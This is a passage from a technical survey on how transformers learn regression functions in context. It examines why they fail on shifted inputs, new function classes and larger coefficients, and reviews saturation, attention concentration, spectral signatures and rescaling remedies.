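This result seems to conflict with that of Kwon and colleagues, whose transformer was trained on three cosines separately and then predicted mixtures of them. The results may differ because those three cosines were fixed, so predicting a mixture only requires estimating three coefficients, which is linear regression on known features. In the experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the frequency changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to find the feature as well as its coefficient. Repeating the line-and-cosine test with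 a single frequency for all prompts could check this explanation.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested extreme members of a class the model was trained on. They drew training frequencies from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and estimated that roughly 100 in a billion prompts would have frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. A direct calculation gives about 23, nearly all above 5. The model's predictions were good for common frequencies and remained good for somewhat rarer ones, but failed for frequencies that were rarer still.

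High frequencies aren't inherently harder here if the labels are exact and there are enough examples. The program described above would have to search a longer list of frequencies, but it could distinguish the right one just as clearly. With a short prompt, however, several frequencies may fit almost equally well, and a longer list contains more of them. The frequency test therefore needs such a program as a baseline, run on the same prompts.

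### Fitting the training class to unfamiliar labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that these failures occur because a transformer given examples from a new class fits the best function it can from its training class. To test this, they trained separate GPT-2-type models on linear functions, on quadratic functions of the form $w^\top(x_1^2, \dots, x_{20}^2)$ and on ReLU networks, then tested each model on all three classes. They also used gradient descent to fit a function from each model's training class to the same examples. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error approached that of this fit.

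If the explanation is right, the error with unlimited examples should end up at the lowest error that any function from the training class can reach. The following table gives this minimum as a share of the mean squared label, assuming no limit on the number of hidden units. It adds cubic functions, which Wang and colleagues also used as a test.

| Trained on | Tested on linear | Tested on quadratic | Tested on cubic | Tested on ReLU networks |
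|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic functions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| ReLU networks | 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 |

An error of 1 means that the best available function does no better than always answering 0. For a linear fit, quadratic labels are effectively pure noise, because $x_i^2$ is uncorrelated with every input coordinate. A model that computes least squares should therefore behave as it did in the test with noisy labels. Its error should peak near 20 examples and then fall, but at 40 examples it should still be about twice the error of always answering 0.

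When Wang and colleagues tested models on new function classes, the ones trained on linear and quadratic functions showed peaks at 20 examples. They call this pattern unique to linear regression, which is too strong, since other models can show it too. But the peak is where one would expect it for a fit with 20 unknown weights.

A least-squares program would also fail on quadratic functions, with the same peak in error. If a model trained on linear functions fails in this way, the failure supports the view that it learned linear regression, and counts only against the broader claim that it learned how to learn functions in general.

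### How strong is the evidence?

The match with gradient descent doesn't establish which procedure the transformer uses. The fitted models were trained for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If the loss was the mean squared error over the examples, a linear model trained this way recovers only about 86% of each weight, even with plenty of examples. The ReLU networks may also have changed the scale of the labels. Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't scale the weights down for the number of hidden units, so with 100 units the labels would be about seven times as large as those of the linear functions.

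Wang and colleagues also trained a single model on all three classes and tested it on four new ones: cubic functions, square roots, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks with a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) in place of the ReLU. On each of them, the model did about as well as the best of the three single-class models, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. (The definition of the square-root class takes square roots of Gaussian inputs, half of which are negative, so that result is hard to interpret.)

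Sums of linear and quadratic functions are the most useful case. Each has 40 unknown weights, so a learner that combined the two classes would solve it exactly from 40 examples. The model had trained on both classes but did only about as well as one trained on ReLU networks alone, so there is no sign that it combined them. This fits with what Yadlowsky and colleagues found for lines and cosines. It fits less well with the results of Kwon and colleagues, since these sums also combine fixed features. Perhaps the results differ because training included ReLU networks, which can approximate such sums by themselves. Training only on linear and quadratic functions would test this.

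Cubic functions test the explanation more sharply. The ReLU networks have no bias terms, so their odd part (the part that changes sign when the input does) is linear, as the formula above shows. Cubic functions are entirely odd, so a ReLU network can fit them no better than a linear function can, leaving 40% of the signal unfitted. If a model trained only on ReLU networks had an error well below 0.40 on long prompts, it would be making predictions outside its training class. It did beat the linear-trained model on cubic functions, but that could come from stronger shrinkage, which helps when part of the signal acts as noise.

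Wang and colleagues next tested whether more training tasks would help. They trained on up to a million linear weight vectors, far above the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, and saw no improvement on quadratic functions or ReLU networks. This does not refute the earlier findings, although Wang and colleagues say it does. Raventós and colleagues tested new linear functions, and training on more linear functions doesn't teach a model what to do with quadratic ones.

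Their theory of selection covers only a mixture of groups of linear tasks, so the evidence for selection among nonlinear classes comes from the experiments. The theory predicts that the groups with lower error on the examples gain weight, which is intuitive for a Bayes predictor. As written, however, the theorem assumes that no eigenvalue of $x_i x_i^\top$ is below 1, which is impossible in more than one dimension because this matrix has rank one.

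### New labels and new rules

A model can also succeed on a new class by finding a similar example and copying its label. Wang and colleagues examined this with a two-step task. The model first has to estimate a linear function of the input, rounded down to a whole number. That number, plus an offset $s$ shared by the whole prompt, determines which vector from a fixed list is the label. With around 50 examples, an earlier example usually has the same label as the query, so the model can find one with the same rounded value and copy its label.

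Three models were trained with offsets of 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 and 100 to 2,000, then tested with offsets of 3,000 to 3,100, whose labels were all new. Only the model trained on the widest range did well. When a quadratic function replaced the linear one at test time, the wider range no longer helped, even if the right label was in the prompt.

A model can learn to handle unfamiliar labels from varied training, but it still has to identify which inputs belong together. The quadratic test may be harder for another reason. If the rounding step stayed the same, the quadratic values spread over a range about 1.7 times as wide, so the query's label is less likely to appear among the examples.

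### Evidence that transformers can compose classes

Fan, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Transformers Can Learn Meta-Skills for Task Generalization in In-Context Learning*. Their transformers effectively learned function classes that were absent from training. They treat in-context learning of one function class as a skill, and propose that transformers also learn "meta-skills" for composing new skills out of existing ones. They argue that transformers can't learn the absent classes without meta-skills.

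That last step is too strong. The test of ReLU-trained models on linear functions shows that a class absent from training can still lie close to the functions used in training. Success on an unseen class is evidence of composition only if no function from a single training class fits the examples well, as with the sum of a line and a cosine. If training includes compositions, a new composition may also be just an unfamiliar member of a larger class. Success on it would still be a real form of generalization, and it needn't conflict with the earlier failures, where training contained no combinations.

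Wang's explanation, that the model chooses among functions from its training distribution, also doesn't account for generalization to new functions within the training class. Transformers trained on a large part of the space of linear tasks can solve linear tasks from the rest of it. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports that models also transition to this kind of generalization in nonlinear regression.

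### What the guarantees for nonlinear regression cover

Recent theory covers much richer classes than linear functions, but most of its guarantees are for new functions from a known distribution. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) study functions of one variable that lie within a distance $\delta$ of some polynomial of degree $d$. They construct a transformer whose early layers compute the powers $1, x, x^2, \dots, x^d$ of every input. A final linear attention layer then fits the labels using these powers as features.

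The construction works for every function in this class, whatever it is called. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, $\cos x$ is within 0.0001 of a polynomial of degree 4, so a transformer built for such polynomials would predict it almost perfectly. For functions further from any such polynomial, the bound on the error contains terms in $\delta^2$ that more examples don't remove. One should check this distance before calling a test class new, because a model trained on polynomials can predict $\cos x$ without being able to learn trigonometric functions in general.

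The guarantee for trained transformers is weaker because it covers only the average error on functions from the training distribution. A trained model could be inaccurate on functions that are rare in that distribution, even if the hand-built one handles them well. The construction also stores the inverse covariance of the powers, which depends on the input distribution, much as the single linear layer does. In experiments with polynomials of degree 4, the error fell faster with the number of training prompts than the bound requires, but training and testing again used the same distribution.

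*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of known features. Its construction keeps a finite set of representative functions from the task family. It uses the examples to find which of these resemble the current task, then predicts a weighted average of their values at the query. This can be accurate for any new member of the family if the representatives cover the family closely. For a function outside the family, the construction can only return such an average, so it describes how a transformer could select among functions within a family. The paper's bound for trained models again assumes that test tasks come from the training distribution.

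Their experiment shows how useful a narrow family can be. They trained one transformer on all quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients, and another on a hidden two-dimensional subspace of those functions. The next table compares the mean squared error of both transformers on functions from that subspace with that of ridge regression on all 21 features.

| Examples | Trained on all quadratics | Trained on the subspace | Ridge regression, 21 features |
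|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

With four examples, the specialised model already has much lower error, because training has taught it the two directions that matter. Someone who didn't know how narrow the training family was would mistake this for very fast learning. The broadly trained model stays close to ridge regression up to 8 examples, but at 20 its error is seven times that of ridge regression. So training on a whole class doesn't guarantee that a model learns the best general method for it, and a model may fail on a new class partly because its method for the old one was weak.

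Zhang's theorem for a single layer of linear attention covers function classes absent from training, but it guarantees only the best linear fit, which for quadratic functions means predicting 0.

### Pretrained language models

It is hard to establish that any function class is new to a pretrained language model. Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) found that large language models could learn various linear and nonlinear functions from examples, but Wang and colleagues point out that the training text may have included statistical data generated by similar functions. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes a comparable test of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and treats sine waves as outside the distribution. Sine waves differ from the linear functions in the same test, but tables of sines are common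 in text, so the class may not be new to the model. Choosing the coefficients at random makes only the individual function new. Without a record of the training data, one can't tell whether a model that predicts well learned the class from the examples in its prompt or selected a class it had already learned in training.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a rule that is unlikely to occur in text. They assigned words to ten classes using a random linear map of the first 30 coordinates of each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside Llama-3-8B. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same ten word pairs repeated, so that it only had to copy.

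The model may have failed because the examples gave too little information about the rule, rather than because the rule was too unfamiliar. The embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, and nothing in the prompt indicates that only the first 30 matter. If the embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, even a method that could read every coordinate would recover only about 5% of such a rule from 200 examples. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 that succeeded on a version of the task, but its embeddings had only 20 coordinates. A fairer comparison would give a standard linear classifier the full Llama embeddings and the same examples. If the classifier also did no better than chance, the test would reveal little about the language model.

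## Finding the cause of a failure inside the network

The tests so far, which compare predictions, can show that a trained transformer fails where least squares would succeed, but several different faults inside the network could produce the same wrong answer. Researchers have therefore also tried to work out what the network computes. Some argue that it uses gradient descent, some that it uses a faster method, and some that it doesn't use any standard regression rule.

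### What a transformer can compute and what training finds

Akyürek and colleagues first asked what a transformer can compute if someone sets its weights by hand. They showed that a single layer can copy numbers between positions, multiply small matrices, divide by a number or apply a linear map. From these operations they assembled two learning algorithms. One is gradient descent. For a single example $(x_i, y_i)$, a ridge penalty $\lambda$ and a step size $\alpha$, the update is

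$$w' = w - 2\alpha\,(x_i x_i^\top w - y_i x_i + \lambda w).$$

A fixed number of layers can perform it, using internal vectors whose length grows in proportion to the dimension $d$.

The other algorithm is ridge regression, which is harder because it needs a matrix inverse. Adding one example changes the inverse in a simple way, however:

$$(A + x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x_i x_i^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i}.$$

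This update divides only by a single number. A fixed number of layers can also perform it, but the network has to store a whole matrix, so the length of its internal vectors grows with $d^2$.

Both constructions process one example at a time and need at least one layer for each. A prompt with 40 examples would need at least 40 layers, but the trained networks have 12 or 16, so they can't be using these exact constructions. If they run a similar algorithm, they must process many examples at once.

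For trained networks, the evidence is mostly that they behave like known regression methods. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions, and also the weights those predictions implied. To estimate these weights, they held the examples fixed, collected the network's predictions for many unlabelled inputs, and fitted a linear function to them. On noiseless problems, the fitted weights were close to those of least squares and much further from those of other methods. In preliminary experiments, they also decoded weight vectors and moment matrices (sums of products of the data, which regression formulas use) from the network's late layers. This is some evidence that the network computes these quantities. But the encoding was nonlinear, so the decoder may have done part of the calculation, and the network may not use everything a decoder can find in it.

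Examining the weights is a more direct approach. According to Hill and colleagues, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* found that trained transformers without feed-forward layers end up with weights similar to those built by hand to perform gradient descent. This is stronger evidence of gradient descent than matching predictions, but the standard model has feed-forward layers, so the result may not apply to it.

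### Gradient descent or a faster method

Fu and colleagues (2023) argue that transformers learn a faster, second-order method. The best-known method of this kind for regression is Newton's iteration for inverting $A = X^\top X$:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(2I - A M_t), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad I - A M_{t+1} = (I - A M_t)^2.$$

Each step of Newton's iteration squares the remaining error. If it starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, then $t$ steps give the same estimate as $2^t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$. With 40 standard Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, Newton's iteration needs seven steps to reduce the slowest part of the error by a factor of 1,000, while gradient descent with the best fixed step size needs about 120.

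This seems to favour a second-order method, because a 12-layer network has room for only a few steps. If every layer performed one step of gradient descent with the same step size, the normalized error after 40 examples would be roughly 0.01, and the model of Garg and colleagues reaches 0.0006. But the step size needn't be the same in every layer. For large problems with twice as many examples as dimensions, $n$ steps with the best choice of step sizes give an error of

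$$\frac{1}{2^{n+1}-1}.$$

After one step, gradient descent has an error of 0.33, close to the 0.34 of a trained layer of linear attention. After 12 steps its error is about 0.0001, lower than the transformer's, so the transformer's final accuracy doesn't rule out gradient descent. Predictions read from successive layers would be better evidence, because they could show how quickly the error falls.

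The tests with rescaled inputs are as strong evidence against Newton's iteration with a fixed starting matrix as against gradient descent with fixed step sizes. Both methods would diverge on tripled inputs and give answers too close to 0 on small ones. To handle tripled inputs as well as the transformer did, either method would have to adjust to the size of the inputs in each prompt.

Agreement in predictions can't settle the dispute, because gradient descent, Newton's iteration, and the example-by-example update with a vanishing penalty all reach the least-squares solution.

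### What the subspace tests exclude

Hill and colleagues conclude that no rule of this kind explains how transformers generalize. They compared transformers with least squares, ridge regression, Bayesian linear regression, gradient descent and kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear relative of ridge regression. Their main evidence is the transformers' failure on inputs perpendicular to the training subspace.

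They also ran the matching experiment on tasks. The inputs covered all 20 dimensions, but the training weight vectors came from a 10-dimensional subspace $A$. When the test weights came from the perpendicular subspace $B$, the model failed in nearly the same way. The model therefore wasn't using least squares in 20 dimensions, but it could have been using least squares within $A$. If $w$ lies in $A$, then $w^\top x = w^\top P_A x$, where $P_A$ is the projection onto $A$, so a model can project the inputs onto $A$ and solve for ten unknowns. This method needs only ten examples, and the model's error levelled off at ten. Models trained on 5- and 15-dimensional subspaces levelled off at 5 and 15 examples.

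Least squares within $A$ would also fail on weights from $B$, because the labels would be unrelated to the projected inputs and would act as noise. Its error would peak near 10 examples, and at 40 examples it would still be about 1.3 times the error of always answering 0. Comparing the transformer with this narrower baseline would show whether it has learned a standard rule for the wrong set of tasks.

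Hill and colleagues also extracted implied weights from the model trained on weights in $A$. The part in $A$ had an average length of 0.35 and the part in $B$ only 0.04, which is again consistent with regression within $A$. The absolute lengths are puzzling, though, because a weight vector drawn from the training distribution has a length of about 3.1, and an accurate model's implied weights should be about that long.

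The evidence against the model following a standard rule is stronger when the inputs are restricted. In that setting, the model's errors differed from those of least squares on the projected inputs, so this narrower baseline does not match the model either.

### The spectral signature

To see what changes inside the network when it fails, Hill and colleagues examined the activations just before the final readout. They compared a model trained only on inputs from $A$ with one trained on the full space. The analysis has five steps:

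1. Run a prompt through the network and record the activation vector at each input's position. A prompt with 40 examples and a query gives 41 vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $Z_p$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $Z_p = U_p \Sigma_p V_p^\top$. The columns of $V_p$ are directions in activation space, ordered by how much of the activations' total squared size they account for.
3. Pool the activations from 20 familiar prompts and decompose them in the same way. This gives a set of reference directions $V^*$.
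4. For each new prompt, calculate the cosine similarity between its first direction and the first reference direction, and do the same for the second. The result is two numbers per prompt.
5. Fit a two-dimensional Gaussian to these pairs for some familiar prompts, and draw the region that should contain 95% of them. Then count how many new prompts fall inside it.

For familiar prompts, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same from prompt to prompt. This is the spectral signature. For prompts from $B$, the activations spread over more directions, and the main ones varied. Over 20 repetitions, the average shares of prompts inside the region were:

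| Model | New prompts from $A$ | Prompts from $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on inputs from $A$ | 94% | 19% |
| Trained on the full space | 91% | 93% |

The 94% only confirms that the Gaussian fits, because the region was designed to contain 95% of familiar prompts. The 19% is more informative, because it means that the test, used as an alarm, would catch about four in five prompts from $B$. The second row is a control showing that the signature depends on what the model trained on and not on anything special about $B$.

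The two directions also matter for the prediction, which is the product of the activation vector and a readout vector. For familiar prompts, they contain 90% of the readout vector's squared length, and the next eight directions contain less than 1%. For prompts from $B$, the first two contain 35% and the next eight contain 39%. When Hill and colleagues discarded everything outside the two reference directions, the mean squared change in the predictions of the model trained on $A$ was 0.195, about 2% of the label variance.

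The readout vector lies along a main direction, which is to be expected, since training rewards the network for making its activations vary along that vector in step with the labels. One of the two main directions may therefore carry the answer, while the other may be mostly the average activation, which the calculation doesn't subtract. If so, the activations on a familiar prompt differ mainly in the answer they carry, and losing the signature would be a symptom of a problem in earlier layers.

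Hill and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between a weaker signature and a larger error. But they pooled prompts from $A$ and $B$, and pooling two groups that differ in both signature strength and error produces a correlation even if the two quantities are unrelated within each group. A correlation among the prompts from $B$ alone would be better evidence.

For now, losing the signature is best treated as a warning sign, because no experiment has shown that it causes the errors. One could test this by removing all activity outside the two reference directions on prompts from $B$. If the error fell substantially, the extra activity was interfering with an answer the network had computed. Otherwise, the network had probably not computed the right answer.

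### Polynomials with larger coefficients

Naim and colleagues look for the cause in the architecture. They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials of one variable, with a separate model for each degree from 1 to 6. Inputs and coefficients were uniform between −1 and 1, and the labels had no noise. At test time, the inputs stayed the same but the coefficients ranged from $-\sigma$ to $\sigma$. Polynomial regression is exact at every $\sigma$. The errors for degree 1 were:

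| Range of coefficients, $\sigma$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, squared error | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Transformer, share of mean squared label | 0.002% | 2% | 15% | 37% | 65% |
| Kernel ridge regression, squared error | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |

The other degrees gave similar curves. The paper calls this a cliff-shaped collapse, which fairly describes the rise from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 2$, where the error grows several thousandfold. But at $\sigma = 2$ the model still misses only 2% of the signal, and its relative error grows fairly gradually from there.

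The predictions of kernel methods are linear in the labels, so multiplying the labels by ten multiplies the squared error by exactly 100 and leaves the relative error unchanged. Even a poor kernel method can't collapse in this test, so the comparison shows only that the transformer's predictions are not linear in the labels.

Garg and colleagues found a much smaller error when they tripled the weights, only 0.3% of the label variance. The range of training labels may explain the difference. Garg and colleagues' training labels were roughly Gaussian, so some were as large as a typical label in the tripled test. In Naim and colleagues' degree-1 task, no training label exceeds 2, which is about the typical size of a label at $\sigma = 3$.

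Models can also fail on inputs no larger in magnitude than those they were trained on. One trained on inputs from 0 to 1 got much worse on inputs from −1 to 0.

A further experiment used ReLU networks of 10 variables. The model's error was 23% of the mean squared label on ordinary prompts and 79% when the labels were ten times as large. Tripling the range of the inputs raised it to 77%. These networks have no bias terms, so tripling the inputs also triples the labels. But multiplying the labels alone by ten raised the error only slightly more, so most of the damage must come from the inputs themselves.

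### Saturated outputs

The first mechanism Naim and colleagues propose is saturation. As the query moves far from the training range, the prediction settles at a constant, which they call a boundary value. They trace this to the final normalization, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size before the readout. If the vector has $m$ coordinates, its length after normalization can't exceed $\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty\sqrt{m} + \lVert\beta\rVert_2$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. This puts a fixed limit on the size of the prediction, so no such model can follow a non-constant polynomial over all real inputs.

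This limit doesn't by itself explain the boundary values. In one version of the degree-1 model, the predictions settled at −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. The same model accurately predicted labels of up to almost 2 in training, so these values are well within its limit.

A short calculation gives a better explanation. Before the final normalization, the activation vector at the query's position is

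$$z = x\,u + p + \sum_{\ell} \Phi_\ell,$$

where $u$ contains the weights that encode the query $x$, $p$ represents its position, and $\Phi_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds. Every layer normalizes its input first, so the $\Phi_\ell$ can't exceed a fixed size. As $x$ grows, the first term swamps the others. The final normalization then removes the size of $x$ and leaves only its sign and the direction of $u$. The prediction tends to one constant for positive queries and another for negative ones, whatever the examples are.

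To test whether the final normalization causes the failure, Naim and colleagues trained a model without it. This and their other changes to the degree-1 model gave the following squared errors:

| Model | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.1 |
| Final normalization removed after training | 434 | 1,676 | 1,558 |
| Trained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 36.0 |
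| Trained with the normalization scale fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 0.85 | 38.7 |
| Trained with flatter softmax attention | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30.4 |
| Trained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 29.7 |
| Two layers of attention, no feed-forward layers | 0.00 | 0.83 | 39.2 |
| Set regressor, no attention or normalization | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 41.9 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
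| Always answering 0 (calculated) | 0.44 | 4.0 | 44.4 |

Removing normalization from a trained model is uninformative, because the readout was trained with it. Training a model without normalization is a fairer test, and that model fails almost exactly as the standard one does. Naim and colleagues conclude that the network does not compute the right answer internally and then clip it.

But this model's output in the test is still bounded, however large the labels become. In the formula for $z$, the labels appear only in the terms $\Phi_\ell$, which can't exceed a fixed size. The first term can grow without limit, but it contains the query, and the queries stayed between −1 and 1. The ablation rules out the final normalization as the sole cause, but it doesn't rule out saturation in general.

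A test of label scale points the same way. Naim and colleagues multiplied all the labels in a prompt by $\alpha$ and measured how much the predictions grew:

$$r(\alpha) = \frac{\text{average size of predictions with scaled labels}}{\alpha \times \text{average size of predictions with the original labels}}.$$

This ratio is exactly 1 for least squares. For the transformers, it fell well below 1 as $\alpha$ grew, with or without the final normalization, so their predictions don't grow in proportion to the labels.

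Saturation can't be the only cause either, because the set regressor, which averages a small network's outputs over the examples and has no normalization, did worse. The hybrid with built-in ridge regression did far better. Its transformer receives only the inputs and turns them into features, and a ridge formula then fits the labels, so its predictions are linear in the labels by construction.

### Concentrated attention

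The second proposed mechanism is that attention concentrates on a small part of the prompt. Softmax attention gives each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score. If the highest score among $n$ positions exceeds all the others by at least $\Delta$, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With 80 positions, a gap of 5 guarantees a weight of 65%, and a gap of 8 guarantees 97%.

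Naim and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was using the effective context size, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where the $a_j$ are the attention weights. It equals $n$ when attention is uniform over $n$ positions and 1 when all attention is on one position. As they widened the range of the query, the effective context size averaged over first-layer heads fell, reaching about 1.8 positions at nine times the training range.

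Even with concentrated attention, the network may still have the information it needs, because different heads can attend to different positions, later layers can collect more, and two exact examples determine a straight line. Concentration also seems unnecessary to explain the boundary values, since the calculation above produces them however the attention is spread.

Naim and colleagues tested for a causal effect by dividing all attention scores in the trained models by a temperature $T$, which flattened the attention. For degree 1 and $\sigma = 10$, the error rose from 27.1 to 30.0 with $T = 2$ and to 40.8 with almost uniform attention. Training with flatter attention or other attention rules didn't prevent the failure either.

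These interventions are evidence against concentration as the main cause of failure when coefficients grow. But the researchers measured concentration under a different shift, using distant queries and ordinary examples, while they tested flattening with larger coefficients and ordinary queries. Whether flattening would help with distant queries remains open.

### Telling the causes apart

A failure may come from saturation, concentrated attention, or the fault seen in a single layer of linear attention, which applies a matrix fixed in training to inputs that need a different one. Four measurements can distinguish these explanations, and they work best on noiseless linear problems with more examples than unknowns, where the correct behaviour is known exactly.

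To test whether the predictions saturate, we can multiply only the labels by several values of $\alpha$ and calculate $r(\alpha)$. If they do, the ratio falls as the labels grow. If the model applies a fixed matrix to the labels, the ratio stays at exactly 1, even when the predictions are badly wrong. We can also shrink the labels of a shifted prompt to their training size. If the relative error stays the same, large labels aren't the cause.

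**Fit a matrix.** Extract the implied weights $\hat w$ from many familiar prompts, using queries of ordinary size, and find the matrix $G$ that best satisfies

$$\hat w = G\,\Big(\frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i y_i\Big).$$

The next step is to apply the same $G$ to shifted prompts. For a single layer of linear attention, $G$ fits both the familiar and the shifted prompts perfectly. The standard 12-layer model should fail this test even on familiar prompts, because no fixed matrix could bring its error below about 0.34 with 40 examples.

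Changing the labels one at a time gives an estimate of how many the prediction depends on. If $s_i$ is the change in the prediction per small change in label $i$, the estimate is $(\sum_i s_i^2)^2 / \sum_i s_i^4$. For least squares with 40 ordinary Gaussian examples, it is about 14. If it drops to 2 or 3 under the shift, the network is ignoring most of the examples. If it stays near 14 while individual attention heads concentrate on a few examples, the concentration is probably harmless.

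Flattening the attention under the same shift that produced the concentration tests whether the concentration causes the failure. The test should also include prompts from the training distribution, to measure how much damage flattening does by itself.

| Measurement | Saturation | Concentrated attention | Wrong fixed matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-scale ratio $r(\alpha)$ | Falls below 1 as labels grow | No fixed pattern | Exactly 1 |
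| One matrix $G$ for familiar and shifted prompts | Overestimates predictions for large labels | Poor fit that varies between prompts | Exact fit on both |
| Number of labels the prediction depends on | Often unchanged, but each label has less effect | Falls to a few | About the same as in training |
| Flatter attention | Little or no improvement | Error should fall | No softmax to flatten |

Some existing results fit this scheme. Garg and colleagues' tests of scale showed that large labels aren't the main cause of the errors on tripled inputs. In Hill and colleagues' subspace test, the labels had their usual size, so saturation from large labels can't have caused the failure.

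A failure may also match none of the three columns. The set regressor has no attention, no normalization and no fixed matrix of this kind, but it also fails on larger coefficients. It may have learned a function that is accurate only in the range that training covered, in which case no single component causes the failure.

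## Changing the training, the architecture or the prompt to reduce failures

Rescaling the prompt can fix some failures without changing the model. Since $w^\top x = (3w)^\top (x/3)$, dividing all the inputs in a prompt by 3 and keeping the labels leaves a valid regression problem, whose weight vector is three times as long. This helps when the inputs are three times too large, because the standard model handles tripled weights fairly well but tripled inputs badly. With 40 examples, Garg and colleagues measured an error of 0.58 on tripled inputs and 0.0278 on tripled weights.

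### Rescaling the prompt by hand

Dividing the labels by 3 as well turns the prompt into an ordinary training prompt. Multiplying the prediction by 3 to restore its scale then multiplies the squared error by 9, from the usual 0.0006 to 0.0054. The table gives the errors for all four scales, again assuming that the published figures are squared errors divided by 20. The last column is calculated.

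| Inputs multiplied by | No correction | Inputs rescaled | Inputs and labels rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 | 0.00007 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 | 0.00015 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 | 0.0054 |

Most of the gain comes from rescaling the inputs. The user doesn't need to know the scaling factor in advance, because a prompt with 40 examples and a query contains 820 input coordinates, enough to estimate their scale to within about 2.5%. On ordinary prompts the factor is close to 1, so rescaling does almost no harm.

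Whether the labels also need rescaling depends on the training tasks. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), a transformer trained on a mixture of linear regressions was somewhat robust to inputs scaled by 0.33, 0.5 or 2, but not to much larger shifts. If such a mixture contains only a few weight vectors, rescaling the inputs alone produces a task whose weight vector isn't in the mixture. Rescaling the labels by the same factor keeps the original weight vector, but it also rescales any label noise, so a model that learned a fixed noise level would apply the wrong amount of shrinkage.

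In all these cases, the user supplies an invariance that the model didn't learn. Least squares gives equivalent answers at every scale, and rescaling by hand gives any other predictor, even a bad one, the same property. On the tripled two-dimensional example from the start, averaging with rescaling predicts 28.5 instead of the correct 21, which is three times its wrong answer on the original prompt. A good score after rescaling is therefore not evidence that the model has learned a method that works at every scale.

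The same trick works for inputs with a shifted mean. Subtracting the average input from every input, and the average label from every label, leaves $w$ unchanged. The model can then predict the centred label of the centred query, and the user adds the average label back. In the test by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz where every input coordinate had a mean of 4, this would produce nearly ordinary prompts, with a slight dependence between the examples.

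For skewed inputs, one could go further and multiply every input by $S^{-1/2}$, where $S = X^\top X/k$, so that the examples are equally spread in all directions. But with this correction, even averaging gives

$$x_{\text{query}}^\top S^{-1}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k x_i y_i\Big) = x_{\text{query}}^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

which is exactly the least-squares prediction. The preprocessing has done the hard part of the regression, and there's little point in using a transformer for the rest.

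### Training on more varied inputs

An alternative is to put the unfamiliar inputs into the training data. An appendix to *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* tests how varied the training inputs need to be. It reverses the paper's main experiment by drawing the weight vectors from the whole sphere and the training inputs from a cap. Models trained on caps wider than about 105° generalized to inputs outside the cap, but the transition was much noisier than in the main experiment. The paper suggests that this may be because the model is given the inputs directly but has to infer the weight vector.

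Every input outside a 105° cap is the negative of one inside it. For a linear function without noise, the pairs $(x, y)$ and $(-x, -y)$ contain the same information, so to handle the inputs outside the cap, a model only has to learn that negating an input negates its label. This symmetry could not help in the experiment by Hill and colleagues, where the inputs lay entirely outside the training subspace.

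The paper also suggests that the transformers of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz failed because their training inputs were too uniform. That may be right, but the cap experiment doesn't test it, because all its inputs have the same length, while the severe mean shift made inputs about four times as long as in training.

More varied training can also make a test easier without making the model more general. Hill and colleagues reduced the errors on rescaled inputs by training on scales 1, 2 and 3, but tests at scales 2 and 3 no longer measure generalization after that training. Tests at scales between the training values or well above 3 still do.

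*Beyond What Seems Necessary* contains a case where a model fits two training scales perfectly and fails in between. Its linear transformer applies a single layer $k$ times, where $k$ is even. Prompts are infinitely long, and the inputs have variance $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$ in every direction. Writing $a$ for the average of the two variances and $b$ for half their difference, the trained model's error at a new variance $\gamma$, as a share of the signal, is

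$$\left(\frac{(a-\gamma)^k - b^k}{a^k - b^k}\right)^2 .$$

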